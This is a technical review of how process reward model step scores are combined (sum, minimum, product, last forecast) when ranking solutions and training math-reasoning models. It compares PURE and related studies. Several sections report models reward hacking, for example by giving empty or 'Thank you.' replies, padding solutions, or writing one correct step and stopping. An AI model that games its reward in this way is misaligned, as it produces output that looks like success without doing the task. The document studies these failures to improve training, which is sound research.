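The policy gradient shows where the dependence on zero comes from. Training can maximise any score for a whole solution by giving that score to every step, as RLOO does with the answer check. For the minimum, both steps of the first solution would get 0.5, and both steps of the second would get 0.2. Training can also subtract the running minimum of the earlier steps from each later step's return. This is a valid baseline because it depends only on the earlier text. The second step's return then equals its running-minimum reward, which is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the first solution and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 in the second.

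PURE makes this change only for the steps after the worst one. It sets their return to 0, as subtracting the running minimum would, but does not shift the returns of the worst step and the steps before it. Cheng and colleagues are right that steps after the worst one do not lower the minimum, but a return of 0 for those steps is neutral only if the other returns also measure changes from the running minimum.

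PURE's rule depends on where zero lies on the score scale, although the objective does not. Adding a constant to every step score can therefore reverse which of two steps the update favours. Suppose the running minimum is $h$. A continuation that stays at or above $h$ gives the next step a return of 0, while one that falls to a lower minimum $m$ gives it a return of $m$. The second continuation is worse, but its return is lower only if $m$ is negative.

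With scores from 0 to 1, every new low above 0 would earn a positive return. PURE would then favour solutions whose weakest step comes late, because more steps would receive the positive minimum. Anyone using a PRM with that scale under this rule would need to shift its scores first.

PURE gives a step a score of zero when the PRM rates it equally likely to be right or wrong. In the complex-number example that Cheng and colleagues published, all the steps they marked as incorrect have negative scores. The rule therefore penalises an error that sets a new lowest score, provided the PRM rates it more likely to be wrong than right. Among steps with positive scores, the rule can still wrongly favour one that is probably correct over one that is almost certainly correct.

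An error that the PRM narrowly accepts is more harmful. In the flamingo problem, the faulty second step scored 0.19, but its return was slightly negative because the third step scored −0.06. If all the later steps had scored above 0.19, its return would have been 0.19. A correct second step that scored 0.9 and was followed by equally good steps would have had a return of 0.

When scores are negative, PURE's returns are in the right order but have the wrong sizes. Suppose the lowest step score so far is −0.60, and a later step scores −0.61. The minimum falls by 0.01, and the running-minimum penalty is the same size. PURE gives the later step a return of −0.61, but would have given it 0 if it had scored −0.59. A tiny difference in score can therefore determine whether a second mistake gets a large penalty or none.

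Subtracting 1 from every score would make all of PURE's scores zero or negative, so the rule would always rank a step that sets a new low below one that doesn't. In the two-step example, the returns would be 0 for the better step and −0.8 for the worse one. The difference of 0.8 would still be too large. No return could be positive, so good steps would depend on the baseline for a positive advantage, and PURE's baseline is often close to zero. The running-minimum reward gives the correct difference of 0.3 even if a constant is added to every score.

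## Does the right way to combine scores depend on what they measure?

The case for the minimum assumes that a low step score means a bad step. This assumption is reasonable if the PRM learned from people who marked mistakes. But many PRMs learn to predict how often a model reaches the right answer from a given point, so a low score from one of them may only mean that the problem is hard.

### Two kinds of label

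A *correctness label* records whether a step is itself right. People wrote the labels in PRM800K, but a language model can also write them. A program can compute a *Monte Carlo label* without judging the step itself, by having a model finish the solution from that step several times and checking the final answers. The soft label is the fraction of attempts that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise.

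In the counting example, a person would mark step 3 as wrong. Suppose a model that continues from the wrong count corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer one time in ten. The soft label is then about 0.1, while the hard label, with eight attempts, has a 57 percent chance of being 1. A correct step would get the same labels on average if the model solved the problem from there one time in ten.

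In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish process reward models (PRMs), which judge the current step, from value models, which predict future success. They argue that Monte Carlo labels train PRMs partly to predict future success. To measure the effect, they trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on different labels and tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution. Its F1 score balances accuracy on faulty and flawless solutions. They also used each PRM to choose the best of eight solutions, rating each solution by the product of its step scores.

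| Labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo, same solutions as the judge | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd, a public dataset) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

Human labels were the best for finding mistakes, even with the fewest samples, but only third best for picking solutions. The test for picking solutions scores only the final answer, and a solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps. A PRM that correctly marks down such a solution may lose accuracy on this test. Comparisons of combination rules mostly use the same test, so they favour rules that predict whether the final answer is correct.

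### Why forecasts call for a different rule

With correctness scores, both the product and the minimum indicate whether every step is right. A Monte Carlo score estimates a different quantity:

$$V_t = P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{problem},\, a_1, \dots, a_t).$$

This forecast already reflects the earlier steps. If it is 0.9 after each of ten steps, the estimated chance of success is still 0.9, but the product of the ten forecasts is 0.35. The last forecast is based on the whole solution, so Zhang and colleagues recommend it as the summary.

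The minimum can also mislead. Suppose a PRM trained on soft Monte Carlo labels scores two solutions to the same hard problem.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A (right) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| Solution B (wrong) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.4 |

Solution A starts with an approach that usually fails, then makes it work. The minimum and the product both give it a lower score because of the risky start, even though the risk has passed by step 4.

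This could not happen if the forecasts were exact. Every wrong solution would end with a forecast of 0, so its minimum and product would also be 0, while a right solution's forecasts would never reach 0. The minimum fails here because the PRM scores the wrong ending 0.4 instead of 0. Real PRMs often give uncertain scores to endings, so this problem can arise in practice.

### Which rule picks the best solution?

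In early work with human labels, Lightman and colleagues (2023), who created PRM800K, found that the minimum and the product worked about equally well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* that low scores were informative with these labels because people had marked the earliest mistake in each solution, so the minimum was 0 whenever a solution contained a mistake.

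Wang and colleagues then tried ten rules on Monte Carlo labels and found that rules that emphasise high scores did better. They compared the maximum and the minimum on GSM8K with three 7-billion-parameter models. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was right.

| Labels and rule | Llemma | Llemma, further trained on MetaMath | Mistral, further trained on MetaMath |
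|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, maximum | 54.7 | 72.4 | 80.3 |
| Soft, minimum | 51.2 | 70.1 | 77.8 |
| Hard, maximum | 50.2 | 68.9 | 78.1 |
| Hard, minimum | 52.4 | 70.8 | 79.2 |

For all three models, the maximum worked best with soft labels and the minimum with hard ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to whether the labels tend to be too low or too high. Soft labels are too low when the model often fails to finish a sound solution, so low scores are unreliable. With hard labels, high scores are unreliable because one lucky attempt is enough for a step to count as right.

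With correctness scores, the maximum would make little sense, because one obviously true step could give a high score to a solution with many mistakes. It can work for forecasts because the early ones tend to be low, so the maximum tends to come from a later step. Including early forecasts can reduce accuracy. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises in which each line counts as a step, adding up the log-odds of all the lines gave an accuracy of 54.2 percent. Using only the last three lines gave 57.8 percent, slightly more than the 56.8 percent of a scorer trained on whole programs.

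The best rule also depends on how the solution's score is used. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, compared seven rules and found that the minimum worked well for picking a single solution, while the product worked well for weighted voting, in which each solution votes for its answer with a weight equal to its score. In one problem, a robot travels 1 kilometre in 2.5 hours, and the solver must find how far it moves in 90 seconds. Of the sampled solutions, 139 gave the wrong answer, 36 metres, and 99 gave the right one, 10 metres. A majority vote would choose 36 metres, but weighted voting favoured 10 metres, with a total weight of 23.7 against 11.3. The product helps here because several doubtful steps reduce a solution's vote to almost nothing.

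Sun and colleagues also found that the last score did poorly for PRMs trained on human labels and much better for those trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels. Zhang and colleagues later attributed this pattern to the difference between scores that measure correctness and scores that are forecasts. They report that the last score clearly beat the product and the minimum across several PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but did worse than both when the labels came from humans or a language model.

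Their detailed results are more mixed. The table shows best-of-8 accuracy in percent for solutions generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The averages cover six mathematics benchmarks. MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, is listed separately.

| PRM | Labels | Last, average | Product, average | Minimum, average | Last, MMLU STEM | Minimum, MMLU STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
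| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 63.5 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 67.7 | 70.6 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | 63.3 | 62.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 62.9 | 64.1 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd data | Monte Carlo | 65.0 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K data | Human | 64.1 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.1 | 71.1 |

On the six mathematics benchmarks, the results roughly follow the theory. The last score does best or ties for best with three of the four Monte Carlo PRMs, and the minimum does best with the human-labelled PRM. On MMLU STEM, the last score trails the minimum by about 3 to 5 points for every PRM. This gap puts the product ahead of the last score in the average of all seven benchmarks for three of the four Monte Carlo PRMs. When a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, the product was ahead for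 all four.

One possible reason is the multiple-choice format, in which the last step may do little more than name an option. The last score also did worse on a set of Chinese college-entrance problems, some of them multiple-choice. Whatever the cause, the kind of label does not determine which rule to use. The differences between rules are small. With the larger model's solutions, the three rules came within 0.2 points of one another on the six mathematics benchmarks for three of the five PRMs.

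The minimum score is sometimes the same as the last score. Zhang and colleagues found that, for four publicly available PRMs, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40 percent of solutions. In those cases the minimum is a score for the answer, although the method appears to be a way of finding the weakest step.

### Training the scorer on the weakest link

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* applies the idea of the minimum one stage earlier, when training the PRM. The training data include solutions and whether their final answers are correct, but no step labels, so the method has to infer which steps caused a wrong answer.

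The paper criticises two existing ways of doing this. *Uniform assignment* fits the sum or average of the step scores to the final result, as in the log-ratio rewards behind PRIME. Every step then gets equal credit or blame, so the two correct opening steps of the counting example would share the blame for step 3. *Causal assignment* uses Monte Carlo labels, which depend on what a model does after the step and can therefore attribute an error to the wrong step.

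The paper's own method, LCA, has the PRM estimate the probability $p_t$ that the solution contains an error up to and including step $t$. It combines these estimates into a prediction for the whole solution:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{p_j/\alpha}} .$$

Training pushes $\hat{p}$ towards 1 if the final answer is wrong and towards 0 if it is right. The weights work like those in PURE's soft minimum, with $\alpha$ as the temperature. But here high values indicate errors, so a low temperature brings $\hat{p}$ close to the highest $p_t$.

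Using the exact maximum did not work. The PRM learned to give values near 0 to every step except the last, where its estimate rose sharply for wrong solutions. Its input at the last step is the entire solution, so it could predict the result there and leave the earlier values near 0. Its ability to locate errors improved at first and then collapsed. Soft weights keep every step in the training signal.

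The paper proves that, for a small enough $\alpha$, the true labels uniquely minimise the expected loss. The main condition is that correct partial solutions must not be too much more common in wrong solutions than in right ones. But the main experiments used $\alpha = 1$, which gave the best results on one part of ProcessBench. At that setting, a step the PRM is certain is wrong gets only 2.7 times the weight of a step it is certain is correct. If only the last of ten steps is wrong and the PRM identifies it perfectly, $\hat{p}$ is 0.23, compared with 0.1 for a plain average and 1 for the maximum. Training can then raise $\hat{p}$ by also raising the error scores of the nine correct steps. PURE's temperature of 0.1 would correspond to $\alpha = 0.05$ on this scale, so PURE puts far more weight on the worst step.

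Even with these loose weights, the method found errors better than other methods that used no human step labels. The table shows average F1 on ProcessBench for PRMs built on two models.

| Training method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| LCA | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| PQM, which learns to rank steps | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| ImplicitPRM, uniform assignment | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| Hard Monte Carlo labels | 21.8 | 27.8 |

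With the larger model, PQM was better on the two hardest parts of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used human labels to train a PRM from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and it scored 56.5.

Cleaner data narrowed that gap. Another experiment used solutions from PRM800K with only one label each, for whether the solution contained any mistake. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the method came close to a PRM trained on all the step labels. Replacing a fifth of the correct solutions with faulty ones, still labelled correct, lowered the average F1 only from 64.3 to 62.0. On reasoning in 14 fields, including law and physics, the method scored 46.0, against 49.5 with step labels. The best temperature there was 0.03, so the right degree of softness varies widely between datasets.

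The method averaged 55.2 percent when choosing solutions on MATH-500, one point more than the best alternative. The paper scored solutions by the product for LCA and the Monte Carlo classifiers, and by the minimum for PQM and ImplicitPRM. It did not use the minimum for the PRM built on the weakest-link principle. The comparison therefore reflects differences between scoring rules as well as between PRMs.

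The principle also has a flaw that better training cannot fix. A solution may contain a mistake that a later step corrects, so its worst step does not make the result wrong. The paper suggests removing retracted reasoning before scoring each stage, but does not test this. It also does not use its PRMs to train a reasoning model. It calls reinforcement learning an open problem because of reward hacking, and suggests that a PRM that needs only final answers would be convenient to retrain alongside the model.

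### From ranking solutions to training a model

Picking the best of eight solutions can make any particular solution at most eight times as likely. A padded solution that a model writes once in a million attempts therefore remains rare, even if the PRM scores it highly. Training, however, can reinforce that solution over many updates until it becomes typical. Even without training, selecting from more candidates can expose some scoring errors. For several scorers, Wang and colleagues saw accuracy start to fall as the number of candidates grew towards 128. They took this as a sign that some wrong solutions were scoring higher than the right ones.

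Ranking also requires only the right order, whereas training depends on the size of the differences between scores. The product of step probabilities and the logarithm of that product always rank solutions identically, but they behave differently as rewards. When the product rises from 0.01 to 0.02, a reward equal to the product increases by only 0.01, while a reward equal to the logarithm increases as much as it would if the product rose from 0.4 to 0.8.

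What the scores measure matters as much in training as in ranking. Solution A's forecasts of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 become −0.6, 0, 0.8 and 1 on PURE's scale from −1 to 1. PURE's exact rule would give the first step a return of −0.6 and the other three steps 0, although the solution is right and those three steps rescued it. A baseline from other attempts at the same problem would offset part of the penalty, because those attempts face the same difficulty. But it would not distinguish steps that rescue a solution from steps that continue it normally.

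The meaning of a zero score also depends on what the scores measure. If a score is a forecast, zero means that the model finishing the solution succeeds half the time, so the same step could score below zero with a weak model and above zero with a strong one. PURE's rule suits the human labels used to train its own PRM, but a Math-Shepherd PRM would need a different rule.

The last forecast would be an odd choice for training, even where it ranks solutions best, because it gives only one reward for the whole solution. When the answer is known, the answer check already provides that reward with fewer errors. Rewarding the change from one forecast to the next, as in the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, preserves the information about individual steps. When the answer is not known, the last forecast could replace the check, but the model could then learn to write endings that the PRM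 overrates.

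## What have experiments comparing the sum and the minimum found?

Cheng and colleagues, who proposed the minimum, made the most direct comparison. They trained the same model with each rule, and training with the sum failed within a few dozen updates. Later studies tested the minimum against the mean or combined it with other PRMs. An earlier experiment, from 2023, found that the minimum lowered accuracy.

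### The PRM, the models and the problems

Cheng and colleagues built their PRM on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They replaced its last layer with one that scores steps, trained that layer alone for three passes through PRM800K, then trained the whole model for one more pass. The PRM reached an average F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, one point above the best score that the benchmark's creators had reported. When the PRM was used with the soft minimum to choose one of 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, 62.6 percent of the chosen solutions were correct, compared with 57.4 percent for a majority vote. An unusually poor PRM therefore probably doesn't explain what happened to the sum.

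Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, and two models that specialise in mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They trained each one under all three reward settings: step scores only, verifiable rewards only, and step scores plus verifiable rewards on a random tenth of the roughly 8,000 MATH problems. The mathematics models trained for 500 updates, about four passes through the problems, and the general model for 1,000. The researchers saved each model every 50 updates and reported results for the best saved version.

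### How the sum failed

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum, using either step scores alone or the mixed rewards. Both runs collapsed at about update 25. By update 80, average accuracy over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. According to *Logs of PURE*, the total step score had risen by update 300, while the share of right answers on the training problems approached zero. Training with the minimum remained stable for more than 200 updates in both settings.

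Each result comes from a single run, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Gao and colleagues saw a similar collapse in their experiment with a smaller model and a different PRM.

However, *Logs of PURE* reports that training on the sum was also stable when all 8,000 problems had known answers, and that the resulting model averaged 51.2 percent. Another table in the log gives 50.9 percent for a mixed-reward run with 8,000 known answers. That table does not state which rule was used, but its row for 800 known answers matches the published results for the minimum on all five benchmarks, so the other rows probably used the minimum as well. If so, the two rules did about equally well, since the 0.3-point difference is smaller than the effect of one more right answer on AMC23, a 40-problem benchmark included in the average.

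In these experiments, the minimum's advantage therefore appears when the PRM supplies most of the training signal. When only a tenth of the problems had known answers, about six of the 64 problems in each update had a verifiable reward, too few to keep training with the sum stable.

Training with the sum can still fail when the model is also rewarded for right answers. Gao and colleagues rewarded right answers on every problem, but their model still learned to pad its solutions. One possible reason is that their step scores, unlike PURE's, could not go below zero.

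### What else changed along with the rule

Replacing the sum with the minimum also changes the size of the reward. Suppose a solution has ten steps that each score 0.8. The first step has a return of 8 under the sum and 0.8 under the minimum, while a correct final answer adds 1 in either case. So the sum gives the step scores about ten times as much influence as the minimum does, relative to the answer check and the KL penalty.

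Dividing every summed return by ten would restore that balance without changing which solutions the sum favors. Cheng and colleagues do not report such a run, so their comparison does not separate the effect of smaller rewards from that of crediting the worst step.

The baseline may also have put the sum at a disadvantage. If the runs with the sum used PURE's formula, their process baseline would have been close to zero for short answers. With mostly positive step scores, nearly every step would then have a positive advantage, and the solutions with the most steps would have the largest advantages. Returns under the minimum are smaller, so a near-zero baseline does less harm.

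Cheng and colleagues report no runs with Clip or Delta, the repairs to the sum that stopped the collapse for Gao and colleagues. They also report no repeated random seeds. Their results show that the minimum beats the plain sum when most problems lack known answers, but not that it beats a repaired sum.

PURE's soft minimum approaches the mean as the temperature rises, so its temperature experiments provide some indirect evidence about the mean. Training at a temperature of 1 still improved Qwen2.5-7B from 38.6 to 42.8 percent, so a bounded total may be enough to prevent the early collapse even when the lowest score does not dominate. The evidence is indirect because the failed runs with the sum started from a different model.

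### Step scores against verifiable rewards

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether training on the minimum can match training on final answers. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over five benchmarks: MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME24 and AMC23. The last column leaves out AMC23.

| Model | Reward in training | Five benchmarks | Without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifiable only | 43.8 | 41.0 |
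| Qwen2.5-7B | Step scores only | 45.6 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 47.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Step scores only | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Both | 53.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Verifiable only | 40.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Step scores only | 40.3 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Both | 43.3 | 40.4 |

Training on step scores alone, which uses no known answers, did about as well as training on verifiable rewards alone. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reported averages are 49.3 with step scores and 48.3 with verifiable rewards. But the five benchmark scores behind the first figure average 48.3, which would make the two settings equal. Two more right answers on AMC23 would raise the average to exactly 49.3, so the error may be in the AMC23 score rather than the average.

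The mixed-reward score of 53.3 depends heavily on AMC23, where the mixed model solved 33 of 40 problems and the other two models each solved 24. The nine extra problems account for 4.5 points of its 5-point lead over verifiable rewards. Without AMC23, the lead is 0.6 points. The four mixed-reward runs in *Logs of PURE* scored 65.0, 67.5, 72.5 and 82.5 percent on AMC23, so the 82.5 percent that contributed to the 53.3 may be partly luck. Reporting the best of several saved versions makes lucky results more likely to appear in the table.

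The other two models provide better evidence for mixing the rewards. Without AMC23, their leads over verifiable rewards are still 3.5 and 3.4 points.

AMC23 also accounts for most of the evidence in the log that too many known answers could do harm. With AMC23 included, the averages were 48.3 percent with 80 known answers, 53.3 with 800 and 50.9 with 8,000. Without it, they are 44.1, 46.0 and 45.6, so the benefit of going from 80 to 800 remains, but the decline from 800 to 8,000 almost disappears.

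### Equal accuracy in 30 percent of the updates

Cheng and colleagues claim that training with step scores is about three times as efficient as training on verifiable rewards alone. In their experiments, the runs with step scores needed around 30 percent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

The run with step scores alone used half the learning rate of the verifiable-reward run, which makes its speed more impressive. But the comparison uses a single benchmark, and the best accuracies on it were close, at 79.4 percent with verifiable rewards, 81.8 with step scores and 82.6 with both. The 2.4-point difference between the first two is 12 problems. When accuracy is rising slowly, a run that is only slightly more accurate can reach a given accuracy many updates earlier.

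Fewer updates also do not reduce compute proportionally, because a PRM with 7 billion parameters has to process 512 answers at every update. Needing fewer updates is most useful where known answers are scarce or where the model's own training takes up most of the compute.

In *Logs of PURE*, the model trained only on verifiable rewards solved the most training problems throughout, although it improved more slowly on MATH-500. Its reward depended on its answers to the training problems, so it may have fitted them more closely without improving as much on new problems.

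The 30 percent figure also doesn't show whether the minimum is better than the sum, because it comes from a comparison of two kinds of reward. Training with a repaired sum might progress just as fast.

### An earlier experiment in which the minimum did badly

Two years before PURE, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a model on four summaries of its step scores in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*: the average, the product, the maximum and the minimum. The minimum and the average clearly lowered accuracy. The maximum did best on GSM8K, where the largest gain was 33 percent relative to the starting model. On MATH, every method that used step scores lowered accuracy, whereas a single learned score for the whole solution raised it by a relative 17 or 18 percent.

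Their PRM learned from PRM800K, as PURE's did, but the two experiments had little else in common.

| | Pan and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters |
| Size of PRM | 300 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Algorithm | PPO with a value model | RLOO |
| Where the reward goes | The whole minimum on the last token of the solution | A weighted score on the last token of each step |
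| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Training problems | MATH and GSM8K | MATH, levels 3 to 5 |

The size of the PRM may matter most. The minimum depends on a single score, so one wrongly rejected step can give a good solution a low reward. If a PRM wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct steps, each independently, 65 percent of flawless ten-step solutions contain at least one rejected step. Such errors don't affect the maximum as long as the PRM recognises one good step. Pan and colleagues also suggest that a larger PRM might have judged complex mathematics better.

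The experiment did not test PURE's return rule, because it put the minimum on the last token, so steps after the worst one also received credit or blame for it. The algorithm's settings also reduced the direct effect of that reward on a token 100 tokens earlier to about 0.6 percent. Credit for the early steps therefore depended mostly on the value model, which began as a scorer of whole solutions.

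Pan and colleagues also used different settings for different rules. The batch size ranged from 126 to 160, and the value model's learning rate was twice as high for the average and the product as for the maximum and the minimum. The maximum and the minimum had the same learning rates and similar batch sizes, so the comparison between them is fairer.

Even the success of the maximum is hard to interpret, because the training capped rewards at 0.7. If the step scores were probabilities, every solution with at least one step scored above 0.7 would have received the same reward under the maximum. That could include most solutions, leaving the model little to learn from the PRM.

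Pan and colleagues did not include the sum in the experiment, and they left rewards for individual steps to later work. Their result shows that the minimum can fail with a small PRM and a weak model, but it is not evidence that the sum works better.

### The minimum against the mean on medical questions

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, tested the minimum outside mathematics by training models on multiple-choice medical questions without using the correct answers. An existing method, TTRL, rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers. With only four or five options, many samples can agree on the same wrong answer, which TTRL then reinforces.

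Their alternative, PROSE, uses a medical PRM with 8 billion parameters to score every step from 0 to 1. The reward for the whole answer is the lowest step score, or 0 if a program cannot extract a final choice. GRPO then compares the rewards of 32 sampled answers to each question. Averaged over four datasets, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 63.5 percent of questions correctly before training, 67.1 percent after TTRL and 74.0 percent after PROSE. The models trained on the test questions, but without the answers. Fan and colleagues report that the gains also carried over to datasets not used in training.

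Fan and colleagues then replaced the minimum with the mean. The reward climbed until it levelled off near its limit, while accuracy fell. With the minimum, the reward continued to track whether answers were correct. They explain the failure by saying that easy steps dilute a flawed one under the mean.

This comparison tests the objective with fewer confounds than PURE's. Both rules keep the reward between 0 and 1, so a difference in range cannot explain why one failed. Rewarding the whole answer also removes the need to decide which steps deserve credit.

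In mathematics, a model trained on PURE's minimum-based scores can gain by stopping after a sound plan. PROSE prevents this by giving 0 to a response without an answer, and no finished answer can earn less. The result therefore supports the minimum together with this rule, and not necessarily the minimum alone.

Fan and colleagues did not test the sum. Because they scored steps from 0 to 1, the sum would probably encourage even more padding than the mean.

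Such comparisons are still rare. Zhang covers 69 papers on credit assignment up to July 2026, including PURE, but does not rank methods across papers whose experiments differ. Rahman and colleagues did not train on the minimum, and neither did Zhao and colleagues in their film-editing experiment. No published experiment appears to have trained the same agent with both rules.

These comparisons also did not test long reasoning or models with more than 8 billion parameters. PURE allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens, while Fan and colleagues allowed 2,048 and switched off the extended reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models they tested. A PRM has many more chances to assign a wrong low score in a solution with hundreds of steps, so results from short solutions may not apply to long ones.

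### The same rule with different PRMs

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) uses PURE's version of the minimum with a different PRM. Its experiments therefore test how much PURE's results depend on the source of the scores, and do not compare the minimum with the sum.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without human step labels or known answers. They gave a language model several solutions, each with a plus sign after every step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error. The probabilities that the model assigned to these signs served as a score for how plausible the supposed error positions were. Reinforcement learning then trained the PRM to choose the positions with the highest scores. For comparison, they trained a second PRM from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the same solutions with human labels.

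Gadetsky and colleagues then used PURE's code to train the same three Qwen2.5 models, with three random seeds per setting. Mixed runs again had verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. An asterisk marks settings in which at least one run ended in reward hacking, so they used the last version saved before that happened.

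| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable only | 47.7 | 52.6 | 43.2 |
| Human-labelled PRM | no usable model | no usable model | 45.8* |
| Human-labelled PRM and verifiable | 47.2* | no usable model | 46.5* |
| Unsupervised PRM | 48.6* | 54.3 | 47.3 |
| Unsupervised PRM and verifiable | 48.2* | 54.1 | 47.2 |

The Qwen2.5-Math-7B results support one of PURE's main findings. On the same three benchmarks, Cheng and colleagues reported averages of 52.7 percent with verifiable rewards and 54.9 percent with step scores alone. The unsupervised PRM produced a similar gain, this time over three seeds. Adding verifiable rewards to the step scores did not raise this model's average in either study, which is further reason to doubt that the 53.3 reflects a large benefit from mixing them.

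For the verifiable-reward run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Cheng and colleagues report an average of 46.0 percent, while Gadetsky and colleagues report 43.2 percent. Cheng and colleagues used the best saved version and Gadetsky and colleagues used the end of training, which may explain part of the gap. The later study also halved the maximum answer length for the mathematics models. On individual benchmarks, the standard deviation between seeds was usually below 1.5 points but reached 4.7 in one case, so differences of a point or two between PURE's single runs are weak evidence of a real difference.

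The human-labelled PRM gave much worse results than PURE's own. All three models learned to exploit it, even when a tenth of the problems had verifiable rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates, almost as early as it had with the sum in PURE's experiments. With PURE's PRM, the same model had trained stably for more than 200 updates, using the same rule and the same dataset of human labels.

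A higher learning rate may have contributed to the failures with step scores alone, because Gadetsky and colleagues used twice PURE's rate for those runs. But both studies used the same rate for mixed rewards, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed with those too. The two studies' PRMs were also built from different models and in different ways. It is unclear which difference mattered, but using the minimum did not by itself prevent an early collapse.

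Models trained for longer without reward hacking when they used the unsupervised PRM. Both mathematics models completed all 532 updates with no sign of it, with or without verifiable rewards. Qwen2.5-7B began to exploit the unsupervised PRM at around update 100, compared with update 30 for the human-labelled PRM. No run summed the same scores, so the results don't show how much of this stability came from using the minimum.

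The PRM also affected what the models wrote after training had gone wrong. With the human-labelled PRM, they gave empty or nearly empty answers, which received a reward of about 0.65. Qwen2.5-7B, when trained with the unsupervised PRM, wrote a single correct step and stopped. For example, when asked for the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote the equations 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3 but did not solve them, and it received a reward of 0.99.

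Gadetsky and colleagues tested whether this difference came from the labels or from how the PRM was trained. They trained a third PRM by ordinary supervised learning, but on labels that the unsupervised PRM had produced. Qwen2.5-7B still exploited this PRM, but it wrote its whole solution as one long step instead of giving empty answers. The researchers concluded that the kind of reward hacking depends more on the pattern of the labels than on the training procedure.

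## Where does training on the minimum still fail?

With step scores as the only reward, every run that Cheng and colleagues trained on the minimum eventually led to reward hacking. They also had problems with an unsuitable baseline and with correct answers full of repetition. Other weaknesses come from the minimum itself and get worse as solutions get longer.

### Empty answers

In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy fell sharply at about update 270, while the reward from step scores rose. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all. A PRM reads a solution from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on later steps. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error and would do no harm at the start of a longer answer, so the PRM gives it a high score.

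Training on the minimum can encourage nearly empty replies. A reply with one harmless step scored 0.8 has a minimum of 0.8, and a ten-step solution can match that only if all ten steps score at least 0.8. Under the sum, ten steps scored 0.8 would earn 8, so training would encourage padded answers more than empty ones.

Cheng and colleagues call this failure inevitable with current PRMs because they read only forwards, but that may be too pessimistic. A PRM that reads forwards has read the whole reply by the last step, so it could judge the whole reply there if it were trained to. A format rule would also help. PROSE, the medical method, gives 0 to any reply without a final answer, but PURE had no such rule. The rule would give 0 to "Thank you." but not to an answer guessed without working.

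PURE's remedy was to add verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems. This kept training stable, but it may not remove the incentive to give empty replies. Suppose an empty reply has a minimum of 0.8, while real solutions have an average minimum of 0.5 and are right 80 percent of the time. A real solution then earns 1.3 on average when the problem has a known answer, but only 0.5 when it doesn't. The prompt doesn't show which problems have known answers, so what matters is the average over all problems, which is 0.58 for real solutions and 0.8 for empty replies. The verifiable rewards may therefore have kept the model from discovering empty replies, even though those replies would still have earned more. The same remedy did not prevent reward hacking when used with Gadetsky and colleagues' human-labelled PRM.

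### One very long step

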